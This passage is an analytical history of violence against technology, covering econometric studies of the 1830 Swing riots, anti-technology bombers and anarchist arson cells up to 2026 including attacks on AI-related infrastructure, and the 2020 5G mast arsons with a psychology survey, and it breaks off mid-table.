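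A comparison like this can understate or overstate how much machines provoked riots. Farmers who expected trouble might not have bought machines, which would hide some of the effect. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers to keep busy that he gave up the plough and had them dig with spades. The comparison would overstate the effect if something that nobody measured, such as harsh landlords, led to both machines and riots.

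They calculate that unmeasured factors would have to matter about 55 percent as much as the measured ones to explain away the result, and they call this ratio high. Economists who use the test commonly look for at least 100 percent, so 55 percent is only modest reassurance.

### Soil as an instrument

To get around these problems, they used an instrument, which in statistics is something that changes the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. For example, a lottery for places in a training scheme changes who gets trained but has no other obvious effect on later wages.

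Here the instrument is the share of a parish's land that is heavy, meaning rich in clay. Early threshing machines paid for themselves only on wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. Wheat was harder to grow on Britain's clay soils because they hold water, so farmers preferred to sow it on lighter land. Farmers on light soil therefore had more reason to buy a machine, and the risk of riots could not affect a parish's soil type.

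Parishes made up entirely of heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with none, and about half as many riots (0.2 per parish compared with 0.4). Heavy soil had no clear link with the share of farm workers, spending on the poor, population density or distance from Elham. It also had no link with unrest before 1830, as one would expect if the soil mattered only once the machines had arrived.

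The estimate comes from dividing one effect of soil by another. Going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil changes the number of riots by −0.218 and the number of recorded machines by −0.034:

−0.218 ÷ −0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine

The published figure, which allows for regional differences, is 6.6. It is sensitive to its denominator, the effect on machines, because that number is so small. If the effect were one standard error larger in magnitude, at −0.042, the figure would be 5.2, and if it were one standard error smaller, the figure would be 8.4.

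### Why 6.4 is probably too high

The estimate of 6.4 is more than sixteen times the simple one, and Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the difference to measurement error. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of them (11 percent) had an advertisement mentioning a machine. Many parishes counted as having no machine therefore had one, which makes the two groups look more alike and lowers the simple estimate.

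But missing machines also raise the larger estimate. If newspaper advertisements covered only one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect of soil on the number of machines would be about nine times as large, at −0.3, and −0.218 divided by −0.3 is about 0.7. On that assumption, 6.4 is the number of riots per *advertised* machine, and each actual machine caused fewer than one riot.

A more serious problem is that the estimate implies more riots than took place. The 9,674 parishes had about 600 recorded machines and 2,980 riots, but at 6.4 riots each, the machines would have caused about 3,800. Allowing for unrecorded machines does not lower this total, because the estimated effect of each machine falls in proportion as the number of machines rises. The margin of error, about 3.2 to 9.5 riots per machine, reduces the problem a little. At the lower figure, machines would have caused about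 1,900 riots, or nearly two thirds of those that took place.

In the discussion paper, Voth and Caprettini offer another explanation. Their method measures the effect of machines only in places where the soil determined whether farmers bought one. These were big wheat-growing parishes that hired many workers for the harvest, so a machine there would have put many people out of work in winter. Machines elsewhere may have caused fewer riots, which would lower the total.

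This is plausible, but it may also mean the instrument is flawed. If wheat parishes had many harvest workers with little to do in winter, those workers might have rioted even without a machine. Soil would then have affected riots through winter unemployment as well as through the machines. The checks on farm workers and poor relief make this less likely but don't rule it out, because the 1801 census did not record how much work people had in January.

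The discussion paper includes a test of this. The link between machines and riots would remain statistically significant unless soil's direct effect on riots made up at least 74 percent of its total effect. That supports the view that machines had some effect, but is weaker evidence of how large it was. If half of soil's effect on riots did not come through machines, the estimate would halve to 3.2.

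Neighbouring parishes may also inflate the estimate of 6.4 riots per machine. Light soil comes in patches that cover many parishes, so a parish on light soil usually had neighbours with machines, and their riots could spread to it. Machines very likely made riots more common, but the estimate is too high to take literally.

### Nearby jobs and lost commons

Caprettini and Voth also divided the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the nearer half as in the more distant half. They argue that a labourer near a factory town could leave and find other work, whereas a man in a remote village had little choice but to stay and protest.

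The link between threshing machines and riots was markedly stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, presumably because families there had nothing to fall back on when they lost the threshing work.

The researchers call both results suggestive. The soil method works poorly when the parishes are split in half, so these are simple comparisons with the weaknesses already described. Parishes near factory towns may also have differed in other ways, such as having higher farm wages, although the gap remains when the researchers compare parishes within the same region.

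In a 2017 working paper, Aidt and colleagues found that enclosure by itself did not predict more riots, and they note that in many places the poor had no common rights to lose. Both findings can be true, since enclosure might have made a machine harder to bear without causing unrest on its own.

### How the riots spread

Riots can cluster on a map for two reasons. Neighbouring villages may riot separately because they tend to have the same soil, wages and machines. Or people may hear about a riot nearby and copy it, which is contagion.

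Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, the published successor to the working paper, separated the two by using time. They followed 10,335 English parishes over the 40 weeks from 28 June 1830. A parish's soil, poverty and machines hardly changed in those weeks, but the number of riots nearby did. So the researchers compared each parish with itself, and asked whether it had more riots in the week after its neighbours had rioted. In simplified form:

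riots this week = the parish's usual level + the national level that week + β × (riots nearby last week)

"Nearby" means within 10 kilometres, or two to three hours on foot. The number β measures contagion. Contagion would be difficult to measure in a modern riot, because news now reaches everyone within hours. In 1830 news travelled slowly enough for the researchers to follow it.

One study found that a riot nearby led to 0.0029 additional riots in a parish the following week, an increase of more than half over the average of 0.0054 riots a week. The average parish had 34 neighbours, so one riot led to about 0.1 others around it a week later.

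At the height of the wave, contagion was much stronger. In the middle weeks, having at least one riot nearby added about 0.05 riots to each parish. Across 34 neighbouring parishes, that makes 1.7 new riots for each old one, and riots multiply when this figure is above 1. The figure best describes the first riot in a quiet district, since one more riot would make little difference in a district that already had twenty. Even then, most villages did not join in. Chilton Foliat in Wiltshire had 79 riots around it in a single week of November, but the average estimate predicts only 0.23 riots there the following week, and the village had one in the whole forty weeks.

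Letters, arson and other acts that needed only a few people spread about twice as readily as machine-breaking and wage riots, which needed a crowd and a suitable target.

The main threat to this method is some other cause that moved across the country at the same speed as the riots. The result barely changed after allowing for local trends in each parish, or after leaving out Kent or the area around London. Travelling gangs would not explain riots a week later, because there is no evidence that rioters camped out overnight. One group from Kintbury in Berkshire covered about 50 kilometres in a day, but this was exceptional. The Journal of Politics, which published the study, replicated its analysis.

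### How large was the contagion?

The best-known figure from this research comes from the working paper, where Aidt and colleagues estimated that each riot with a purely local cause led to 2.65 others. They used a different method, comparing the total number of riots in each parish with the totals in neighbouring parishes. On average, each riot directly produced about 0.73 others, each of those produced about 0.73 more, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.73), or about 3.7 riots. The paper's exact average is 3.65, which includes the original riot.

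In the later week-by-week study, one riot in an average parish led to about 0.13 others in the long run, roughly a twentieth of the earlier 2.65. The gap is partly because 0.13 averages the explosive weeks of November with many quiet ones. The older method probably also overstates contagion, because it cannot fully separate copying from unmeasured conditions that neighbouring villages shared. The true figure probably lies between the two.

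Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021) found in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* that the spread of riots more than tripled the direct effect of a change in local conditions, which is close to the older result. Leon and Leon-Ablan are the same person.

### Fairs, newspapers and local organizers

News of the riots seems to have travelled mostly by word of mouth. Aidt and colleagues studied the effect of neighbouring parishes and of country fairs, where farmers, traders and labourers from a wide area met once or twice a year. Fair dates were fixed long in advance, so riots could not have influenced them. In the week after a fair, riots increased in the parishes around it, but almost only when there had already been riots near the fair. Norwich held a fair on 27 November 1830, and two days later rioting broke out in several parishes around the city.

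Riots did not spread measurably faster to parishes near a coach stop or a town that printed a newspaper. Most labourers could not read and seldom travelled far. The working paper had found stronger contagion near both, with the caveat that these parishes might differ from others in ways unrelated to news. Living near a printing press is also a rough measure of who heard the news, since one copy read aloud in an inn could reach a whole village.

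Local organizers probably helped the riots spread. Nobody kept a list of them, so the researchers used petitions to Parliament about slavery, Catholic rights and electoral reform as a sign that a parish had politically active people. About a quarter of parishes had sent one, and riots spread to them more readily. Aidt and Leon-Ablan add that potential leaders helped riots spread but did not seem to start them. The arrest records fit this account, since about 16 percent of the 1,270 people with a known occupation were craftsmen or traders, many of whom could read. But petitions are an indirect measure, and a village that sent them may also have had more newspapers, more money or a busier inn.

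When a riot led to arrests, fear of punishment reduced rioting in the same parish the next week, but not in neighbouring parishes. This suggests that labourers did not consider news of arrests elsewhere when deciding whether to riot.

In Griffin's account of the first trials, by contrast, protests spread rapidly overnight after a court gave the first machine-breakers only four days in prison, although it could have transported them for seven years. One unusually lenient sentence may have mattered more than the average arrest. The study also had no systematic record of concessions. News that farmers in the next village had raised wages could have encouraged labourers more than arrests frightened them.

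### Reform and the later use of machines

The riots may have helped to bring about electoral reform. Wellington had refused to change the electoral system, and his government fell while the riots were at their height. The Whigs who replaced him passed the Great Reform Act in 1832, which gave the vote to more men with property and redistributed seats in Parliament.

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck compared places where voters had been exposed to different amounts of rioting, and concluded that fear of revolution played a critical part in the success of the 1832 Reform Act. This comparison is better evidence than the timing alone, which could also be explained by the Tory divisions that brought down Wellington's government and the wide support reform already had in the towns.

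Farm labourers gained little from the Act, which did not give them the vote. A parliamentary inquiry into the unrest largely blamed the Poor Laws.

It is less clear whether the riots kept the machines away. Hobsbawm thought they did, and wrote in 1952 that threshing machines never returned on anything like the old scale. Voth and Caprettini tested this in a discussion paper revised in 2019, using newspaper advertisements for threshing and mowing machines from eight years between 1832 and 1853. Parishes at an average distance from an attack on a machine had 42 percent more of these machines than parishes that had an attack. They also had about a third more inventors who registered patents between 1832 and 1843.

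Neither finding appears in the article that Caprettini and Voth published in 2020, and there are reasons to be cautious about both. According to the discussion paper's summary, adoption and patenting slowed "for decades", but the patent records cover only twelve years after the riots. They also leave out parishes close to manufacturing centres, where inventors registered about three quarters of all patents. The machine figures depend on newspaper advertisements, and a farmer whose neighbour had lost a machine to rioters might have bought one but not wanted it mentioned in a newspaper.

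## Anti-technology bombers and arson cells, 1978 to 2026

The knitters and farm labourers broke particular machines that were taking their work or lowering their wages. From the late 1970s, a different kind of attacker, working alone or in a very small group, saw modern technology as one harmful system and wanted to get rid of all of it.

### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski aimed his bombs mainly at researchers and executives, killing three people and injuring 23 between 1978 and 1996. In 1995 he threatened to keep bombing unless his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, appeared in print, and The Washington Post published it. Federal agents arrested him in April 1996.

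According to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, Kaczynski argued that humans are biologically unable to adapt to a technological society. By technology he meant a self-perpetuating system that traps even the people nominally in charge of it. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask for better laws or kinder owners.

The same belief makes his choice of victims odd. If nobody controls the system, killing a professor or an executive changes nothing, because someone else will take over the work. The bombs were far more effective as publicity, since they got his manifesto into a national newspaper. Anarchists have long used the term "propaganda of the deed" for attacks meant to sway the public and encourage others to copy them.

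Ted Kaczynski's politics are hard to label. In an April 1995 letter to The New York Times, he called himself an anarchist because he wanted to break society up into very small, independent units. He wrote as "we", though he worked alone. Radical environmentalists wrote to him after his arrest, but the resulting alliances soon collapsed. He wanted to bring down industrial society for the sake of human beings, and any benefit to nature came second.

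Kaczynski's influence came late. He said that he had no one willing to put much time into research for him until 2011. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016) he predicted that most people would reject revolution until the system suffered a major crisis, when a prepared minority would take power. In the meantime, he wrote, members of this minority could practise leadership by running a journal, and should turn anger over such things as jobs lost to automation into "purposeful action". Some Luddites had shared that grievance, but Kaczynski saw it as a way to find recruits. He died by suicide in 2023, aged 81.

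Kaczynski's admirers otherwise hold widely differing views. Anders Breivik, the far-right terrorist who attacked Norway in 2011, copied passages of Kaczynski's manifesto into his own. Members of Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group, reportedly tried to contact Kaczynski in prison, although he rejected white supremacism. Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, reportedly gave the manifesto four stars on a book review site. The review is weak evidence that the manifesto influenced him, since many harmless people have read it too.

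On 3 April 2026 Italian authorities arrested a 26-year-old in Rome for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. Lubrano describes him as an anarcho-primitivist, someone who wants people to abandon civilization and return to a pre-industrial life. The man ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly used it to encourage attacks on major institutions. Very few followers of such an account would probably turn to violence, so the size of its audience is a poor guide to the danger.

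### The Earth Liberation Front and the Informal Anarchist Federation

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a loose network of radical environmentalists, destroyed property in the United States and took care not to hurt anyone. Its members wanted to end modern civilization, and many also belonged to the Animal Liberation Front, which was more concerned with animal rights. HSToday counts more than 189 arson and vandalism attacks by the two networks over three decades, with no deaths. The two networks did nearly $43 million of damage within six years, including $12 million at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, that ELF members attacked in 1998.

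The Earth Liberation Front belongs at the edge of this history because it opposed technology mainly for harming nature, and its targets included a ski resort, which is hardly advanced technology. It matters mostly as an early model of a leaderless network, which later groups adopted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government cracked down on domestic terrorism, and the FBI ran the Operation Backfire investigation from 2004 to 2008. HSToday credits the crackdown with much of the network's decline.

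In 2012, members of the Informal Anarchist Federation wounded the head of a nuclear engineering company in Genoa. The federation is part of insurrectionary anarchism, whose followers favour immediate attacks by small groups. They see technology as the visible form of state and corporate power, and believe that a "techno-elite" is using it to build a "prison-society" in which machines watch and control everyone. According to GNET (2025), contributors to issue 13 of the anarchist magazine 325 treated AI as the most visible expression of this system. HSToday links such publications to an arson attack on a Berlin microchip factory in June 2025.

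The shooting in Genoa was unusual, since insurrectionary anarchists tend to avoid lethal violence. The federation has no clear end date, and Lubrano still named it in 2026 as an example of a terrorist anarchist network. Anarchists reject leaders on principle, so nobody could call off a campaign.

### Individualists Tending Towards the Wild

ITS, a group usually known by its Spanish initials, appeared in Mexico in 2011, when it sent mail bombs to nanotechnology researchers, a tactic it took from Kaczynski. It also killed a nanotechnology scientist that year. The group later spread to Chile and Argentina. In 2017 it sent a parcel bomb to the home of Óscar Landerretche, head of the Chilean copper company Codelco.

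ITS declared war on technology, science and "modern hyper-civilized humanity". Unlike Kaczynski, who had wanted to free people from the system, ITS blamed people for being part of it and rejected any distinction between the innocent and the guilty. Its members did not expect to win, and described themselves as defending or avenging nature until their own extinction. They praised the jihadist group ISIS, the Christchurch mosque shootings and Covid-19 for damaging society.

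Kaczynski repudiated ITS in 2012, and by 2016 several other extremist groups had done so too. According to HSToday, this isolation made the remaining members more radical. Lubrano reports that ITS claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined in recent years. The true number is uncertain, because the group had reason to exaggerate to look frightening and falsely claimed several murders in the United States.

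### Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to explain what such different people have in common. It finds three recurring fears in the history of resistance to technology. The fear for material security is that machines will take away people's livelihoods, as the Luddites complained. The fear for ontological security is that technology weakens people's ties to each other and to nature. The existential fear is that technology will eventually destroy humanity.

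He argues that violent anti-technology extremism grew out of the existential fear. Its adherents no longer try to regulate or reform technology, and he finds them in three milieus, or circles of people with shared beliefs:

| Milieu | Objection to technology | What they expect | Usual targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchists | It lets elites build a "prison-society" | A conflict that has already begun | Infrastructure, research centres, technology companies |
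| Eco-extremists, such as ITS | It is the enemy of wild nature | Civilization will destroy itself | Research centres, universities, banks, shopping malls, public events |
| Eco-fascists | It breaks the bond between a race and its land | A race war, then a return to an idealized past | People of other races, "race traitors", infrastructure |

In his view, all three see technology as a single "megamachine" that includes the people who run and use it. They believe they are defending something natural or human and that a catastrophe is close. They also think that individuals and small cells, acting without orders, can hasten the collapse of civilization, a strategy known as accelerationism.

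Lubrano divides their targets into two kinds. Attacks on representatives of technology, such as scientists and executives, are propaganda of the deed. The man accused of firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026 allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example". Attacks on infrastructure, such as power lines and data centers, are meant to make the system fail. Lubrano thinks extremists now concentrate on AI because their idea of which infrastructure matters most changes as technology develops.

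The account fits Kaczynski, ITS and the anarchist cells well, but its three fears overlap. Kaczynski's complaint that people cannot adapt to industrial society seems to express ontological fear at least as much as existential fear. Existential fear alone is a poor marker of extremism, because serious researchers share it. Lubrano's criterion that extremists have given up on reform and accept violence is better.

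Eco-fascism fits the anti-technology label less well. Lubrano cites the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, as a recent eco-fascist attack, and the Christchurch gunman called himself an eco-fascist the same year. But he chose his victims because they were Muslims, and his manifesto was mostly about immigration and birth rates. Counting attacks like his as anti-technology violence would greatly increase the death toll. It seems more reasonable to treat them as racist attacks by people who also disliked parts of modern life, and to keep the anti-technology label for cases where hostility to technology helped determine the target.

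Accelerationism may not fully explain the attacks on infrastructure. No such attack has come close to bringing down a city, let alone a civilization, and some attackers seem to have wanted something more limited. When anarchists sabotaged the power supply in Grenoble in 2022, their targets were two companies that made microelectronic components and semiconductors. The outage also affected thousands of people and hundreds of other businesses.

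### Tesla and the Berlin power cuts

The Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") is a German anarchist network that has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, mostly on railways and power lines. In 2024 it sabotaged Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, and stopped production for several days. Tesla put its losses at several hundred million euros. In its statement, the group accused the company of exploiting workers, harming the environment and promoting surveillance. According to Abrams, it also called Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, a "techno-fascist".

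Anarchist blogs then spread a call for more attacks under the title "Welcome Spring, Burn a Tesla". Attacks on dealerships followed in spring 2025 in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin, Dresden and other cities. Movements such as Tesla Takedown were leading the lawful pickets at the same time, which made the two easy to confuse. But the call suggests that the arson had a separate origin from the pickets, and anarchists had attacked the company before, including in Frankfurt in 2023.

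Attacks on Berlin's electricity supply have affected many more people. In September 2025 arsonists cut off power to about 50,000 homes and businesses around the Adlershof technology park, some of them for days. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) put the damage at up to 70 million euros. In March 2026 police searched 17 homes and other premises in four places, and by July four people aged 28 to 36 were under investigation. All four have challenged the seizure of their devices in court.

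On 3 January 2026 another arson attack cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin. The Vulkangruppe claimed the attack, saying it was aimed at the fossil fuel industry and the power demand of AI data centers. About 100,000 people, roughly one Berliner in forty, had no electricity or heating for days in freezing weather. HSToday reports that four hospitals also lost power. The outage was the city's longest since the Second World War.

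The attack also did political damage to Kai Wegner, the mayor, but not to the AI industry. Critics blamed him for his handling of the crisis, and he later decided not to lead his party into the September election. In July Mandurino, citing the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, reported that federal police had identified suspects, but the police had released no details.

On 7 April, three months after the Berlin attack, arsonists attacked the building site of a new technology centre at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. At about the same time, attackers hit electrical facilities that supply arms factories near Bourges in France. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks, in each case citing the link between technology, research and war. Lubrano concludes that attackers like these choose similar targets but don't belong to a coordinated campaign. Shared texts could explain the similarity.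 Kaczynski's manifesto could inspire people on other continents fifteen years after his arrest, whereas the Swing riots had spread to parishes within a few hours' walk.

### Is the violence increasing?

Lubrano argues that anti-technology extremism has been growing quietly for about fifteen years and that the violence is escalating. He has no database of attacks and relies on a series of examples, which are weak evidence for a trend. Recent attacks are easier to remember, and analysts are now more likely to notice a hostility to technology that they would once have classified as anarchism. Growth elsewhere also has to be weighed against the decline of the ELF and ITS.

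The nearest thing to an official series is in Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), from the EU's police agency. It has no category for anti-technology attacks, so the closest match is left-wing and anarchist terrorism. These figures include failed and foiled attacks:

| Year | Left-wing and anarchist attacks | All terrorist attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
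| 2023 | 32 | 120 | 27% |
| 2024 | 21 | 58 | 36% |
| 2025 | 12 | 45 | 27% |

The number of attacks fell by more than 60 percent in two years, while the left-wing and anarchist share rose and then fell. The share for 2023 is artificially low because France reported three years of separatist attacks at once. Without the 26 from 2021 and 2022, the total for 2023 would be 94 and the share 34 percent. Lubrano gives the share as 26 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025, but those are the years Europol published the figures, and the attacks happened a year earlier.

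The figures don't necessarily show that the threat is shrinking, because each government reports only what it classifies as terrorism under its own laws. In 2025 Italy reported eleven of the twelve left-wing and anarchist attacks and Greece reported the other. Germany reported none, despite the Adlershof fire. France also reported none, despite an arson attack on the power supply during the Cannes Film Festival, which affected about 160,000 homes, and the arson at a data center site near Paris in November. *Europol TE-SAT 2025* (Riehle, 2025) similarly reports that 18 of the 21 attacks in 2024 were in Italy.

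Adding the three missing attacks would bring the 2025 total to 15, still well below the 21 in 2024. The 2025 count would have to be missing nine attacks to match 2024, and more if governments also left out attacks in 2024, which is likely. So the decline in what Europol measures is probably real, but it may have little to do with technology. Europol found hostility to Israel in seven of the ten claims of responsibility it examined for 2025, and lists opposition to technology only among several additional themes.

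Classifying attacks causes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Lubrano includes the sabotage of French railways at the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics, which disrupted about 800,000 people's journeys. The email claiming responsibility criticized the Games as a celebration of nationalism and a testing ground for mass policing. Lubrano suggests that this may refer to AI surveillance, but one could just as easily classify the attack as opposition to nationalism or the police.

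In early September 2026, German police searched for a man suspected of a series of attacks on the power grid. Officials in two states could not at first rule out the involvement of a foreign power. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) reported the arrest of a 48-year-old and said that letters found at the scenes justified the attacks as a fight against fossil fuels. The day before the arrest, Reuters' *Berlin police probe substation fire amid series of attacks on grid* (2026) described a fire in the Moabit district that police had not yet confirmed as arson. In October, a previously unknown group, Kinder des Zorns ("children of wrath"), claimed responsibility for a fire that had probably caused a power cut in Berlin's Marzahn district. Steinmüller (2026), in *Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin*, described the group's letter as critical of capitalism.

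A broad count of attacks on infrastructure could include all three incidents, while a count limited to people who said they opposed technology might include none. German domestic intelligence agencies use another category, attributing sabotage of the power and rail networks to left-wing extremists, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Gezielte Angriffe auf Stromnetz*.

There is better evidence that some attacks have become more disruptive. The power cuts around Cannes, at Adlershof and in Berlin in January 2026 each affected at least 45,000 homes and businesses, compared with thousands of people in Grenoble in 2022. But four incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the number of people cut off depends partly on luck.

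Most of these attacks have caused few direct casualties. Europol recorded no victims of left-wing and anarchist terrorism in 2025 or in previous years, because the targets were mainly buildings and vehicles. By comparison, jihadist attacks killed five people and injured 81 in 2025. Casualty figures may exclude people harmed by a winter power cut.

More worryingly, Europol reports that some countries saw harsher tactics in 2025 and a growing willingness among violent left-wing and anarchist extremists to treat certain individuals as legitimate targets. Lubrano is also more troubled by attacks on individuals than by sabotage, though he considers them far less severe than jihadist and right-wing terrorism. An annual count of attacks would not show this kind of escalation, because burning a cable and shooting an executive would each count as one attack.

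## Arson at phone masts, 2020 and 2021

In spring 2020 people in Britain began setting fire to phone masts after a false rumour linked 5G signals with Covid-19. Unlike the anarchist cells, the arsonists had no known organization. Those who explained themselves in court objected to one kind of equipment rather than to technology as a whole.

### 5G and the older fear of masts

5G is the fifth generation of mobile phone technology. Like 4G, it sends calls and data by radio between handsets and base stations, the antennas and electronics that operators fix to masts and rooftops. British operators launched it in 2019, mostly by adding equipment to existing masts in busy places. By September 2020, Ofcom, the communications regulator, counted about 3,000 base stations with 5G, ten times as many as a year earlier. Only about 8 percent of urban base stations had it, and it served just over 1 percent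 of active mobile devices.

These radio waves are non-ionising, which means they have too little energy to break the chemical bonds in DNA. Strong radio waves can heat body tissue, so international guidelines limit people's exposure. Ofcom measured radio waves near 5G base stations at 22 locations in ten cities, and the highest level was about 1.5 percent of the limit.

Some people feared phone masts before the pandemic gave them a new and more urgent reason to. *5G-coronavirus conspiracy theory spurs rash of telecom tower arson fires* (Seal, 2020) noted that worries about cancer were already slowing the introduction of 5G in Switzerland. *Burning Cell Towers, Out of Baseless Fear They Spread the Virus* (Satariano and Alba, 2020) reported that Russians had promoted unsupported claims that 5G caused brain cancer, infertility, autism and Alzheimer's disease. People had also attacked some 5G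 masts before the pandemic.

### How the rumour spread

On 19 January 2020 someone on Twitter pointed out that Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began, had more than 5,000 5G base stations, and asked whether the cause was a disease or 5G. Three days later a Belgian news website quoted a doctor as saying that 5G was harmful and might be linked to "current events". The article reached up to 115,000 people before the publisher deleted it.

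The rumour spread quickly in March. One YouTube video got about two million views before the site removed it, and the actors Woody Harrelson and John Cusack posted about 5G to their large followings. Satariano and Alba found 487 Facebook communities promoting the theory, which together gained nearly half a million followers in two weeks.

The theory had particular appeal in Britain. In January the government had allowed the Chinese company Huawei to supply 5G equipment, and conspiracy theorists connected this with China's secrecy about the virus. After the lockdown began on 23 March, some of them claimed its real purpose was to let workers put up masts while nobody was watching.

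The BBC's *Coronavirus: 20 suspected phone mast attacks over Easter*, citing the fact-checking charity Full Fact, described two main versions of the theory. In one, 5G weakened the immune system. In the other, the virus used radio waves to communicate and choose its victims. This second version seems to come from a biologist's disputed claim that bacteria can produce radio waves, but the virus is not a bacterium. Neither version could explain why Covid-19 was spreading in British cities that had no 5G.

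### The fires of April and May

On 2 April arsonists attacked a mast in Birmingham and telecoms equipment in Belfast. Two more fires followed in Liverpool the next evening. By 10 April there had been more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism, and people had harassed telecoms workers in about 80 other incidents. BT's chief executive said that 39 of the company's engineers had faced verbal or physical assault, including death threats (ISPreview, *39 BT Engineers Assaulted by “Mindless Idiot” 5G Conspiracy Theorists*, 2020).

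Mobile UK, the mobile operators' trade body, reported 20 more suspected arson attacks over the Easter weekend of 10 to 13 April. One was on a mast serving Birmingham's Nightingale hospital, a temporary site for Covid-19 patients. By early May there had been 77 arson attacks since 30 March, along with 13 other acts of sabotage and 180 reports of abuse of staff, according to an excerpt from WIRED in Slashdot's *Dozens More Arson Attacks on UK Phone Masts Over 5G Conspiracy Theory*. The Canary's *Around 90 mast attacks recorded during coronavirus lockdown* (2020) put the total number of arson attacks at 87 by 26 May.

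ISPreview put the number of damaged masts at 33 just before Mobile UK announced the Easter attacks. If that count included none of the Easter attacks, there were about 53 attacks in the first two weeks, or 25 a week. The rate then fell to about eight a week until early May and three a week for the rest of the month. Attacks were therefore becoming much less frequent while newspapers were still reporting rising totals.

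Most of the masts that arsonists hit had no 5G equipment, according to Sbeglia Nin, in *5G, COVID conspiracy theory claims 77 UK phone masts*. Some people also wrapped barbed wire around telephone poles that carried only landlines. These mistakes were to be expected, because few base stations had 5G and operators had put most 5G equipment on existing masts. Luddites could usually tell a wide frame from a standard one, whereas the mast arsonists were often wrong about the equipment as well as the danger.

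The attacks spread abroad. The Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf reported four in the Netherlands in the week before Easter, and in one of them the attackers left an anti-5G slogan on the damaged equipment. Two masts burned in Ireland on Easter Sunday, but neither was used for 5G. The NZ Herald reported 18 mast fires in New Zealand, and Northumbria University's *Belief in 5G COVID-19 conspiracy theories linked to violence, reveals Northumbria study* mentions attacks in more than a dozen countries.

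Copying probably helped to start the wave. The rumour had been online for ten weeks before the April fires, so belief alone does not explain why more than 30 attacks came within nine days. People shared and celebrated videos of burning masts on Facebook, where news of an attack could cross the country within hours. In 1830, news of the Swing riots had spread from parish to parish, mostly by word of mouth. The lockdown and the celebrity posts could also explain the timing of the mast fires, because they reached everyone at once shortly beforehand. Without a week-by-week comparison of places, like the one for the Swing riots, it is hard to say how much of the wave was due to copying.

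### Who the courts convicted

Michael Whitty, a 47-year-old from Kirkby, near Liverpool, was the first person prosecuted in Britain for such an attack, according to Mobile Europe's *Man receives three-year jail sentence for mast fire*. He admitted setting fire to a mast's equipment box in early April 2020, and in June a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Witnesses had seen three men run from the fire, but police never traced the other two.

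The BBC's *Coronavirus: Man jailed for 5G phone mast arson attack* reports that police found searches about 5G on Whitty's phone, discussions in chat groups, and pictures of other masts around Liverpool. His lawyer said his view of the masts was genuine. He had 29 previous convictions, including for assault and possessing a firearm, though the judge credited him with real remorse and charity work. The fire caused £10,000 to £15,000 of damage and put the mast out of action for 11 days. Data Center Dynamics reported that the mast was 4G.

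Christine Grayson, from York, had no such record. She was about 60, a grandmother and a regular charity fundraiser. She joined an online chat group in 2021 after becoming convinced that 5G masts were linked to the Covid-19 vaccine. In 2023 a jury found her guilty of conspiring to damage masts, and the judge sentenced her to 12 months. BreakingNews.ie quoted him as saying that she "did not get beyond the planning stage". He also told her she had known there were lawful ways to express her views.

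Darren Reynolds, who stood trial with her, also opposed 5G, but the jury cleared him of the mast plot. It convicted him of eight terrorism offences, and he was sentenced to 12 years. The offences were linked to views that the BBC's *5G: York anti-vaccine protester jailed over phone mast plot* described as extreme right-wing, antisemitic and racist. His case shows that someone who opposes a technology can have violent ideas that come from elsewhere.

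Two convictions are too few to describe a typical mast arsonist. They also come only from cases the police solved, and people who leave evidence or write about their plans are easier to catch.

### Belief, anger and support for violence

Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson, psychologists at Northumbria University, tested whether people who believed the 5G rumour were more likely to support the attacks. For *Pylons ablaze* (2020), they surveyed 601 British residents on 10 April 2020, eight days after the first fires. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to search afterwards for a result that fits.

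Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements about the rumour, such as that somebody was hiding the truth about 5G and Covid-19. They then rated how angry they felt at that moment. Next they read a short BBC report about the mast fires and were asked whether the fires were justified and how likely they would be to do something similar. They answered the same two questions about a list of possible responses to 5G, including arson. Finally, they filled in a scale measuring paranoia, the belief that other people are hostile to them personally. A conspiracy theory, by contrast, usually accuses powerful groups of harming society as a whole.

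Jolley and Paterson expected belief in the rumour to make people angry, and anger to make them more accepting of violence. A mediation analysis tests this by dividing the link between belief and violence into the part that goes through anger and the part that does not. For the question of whether the mast fires were justified, it gave:

total link = link apart from anger + link through anger

0.44 = 0.43 + 0.01

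So if two people were alike in age, gender, education, experience of Covid-19 and general tendency to believe in conspiracies, but one scored a point higher on belief in the 5G rumour, that person rated the fires 0.44 points more justified. The four results on 5G were:

| What participants rated | Total link with belief | Apart from anger | Through anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mast fires are justified | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
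| Willing to do something similar | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Listed violent acts are justified | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
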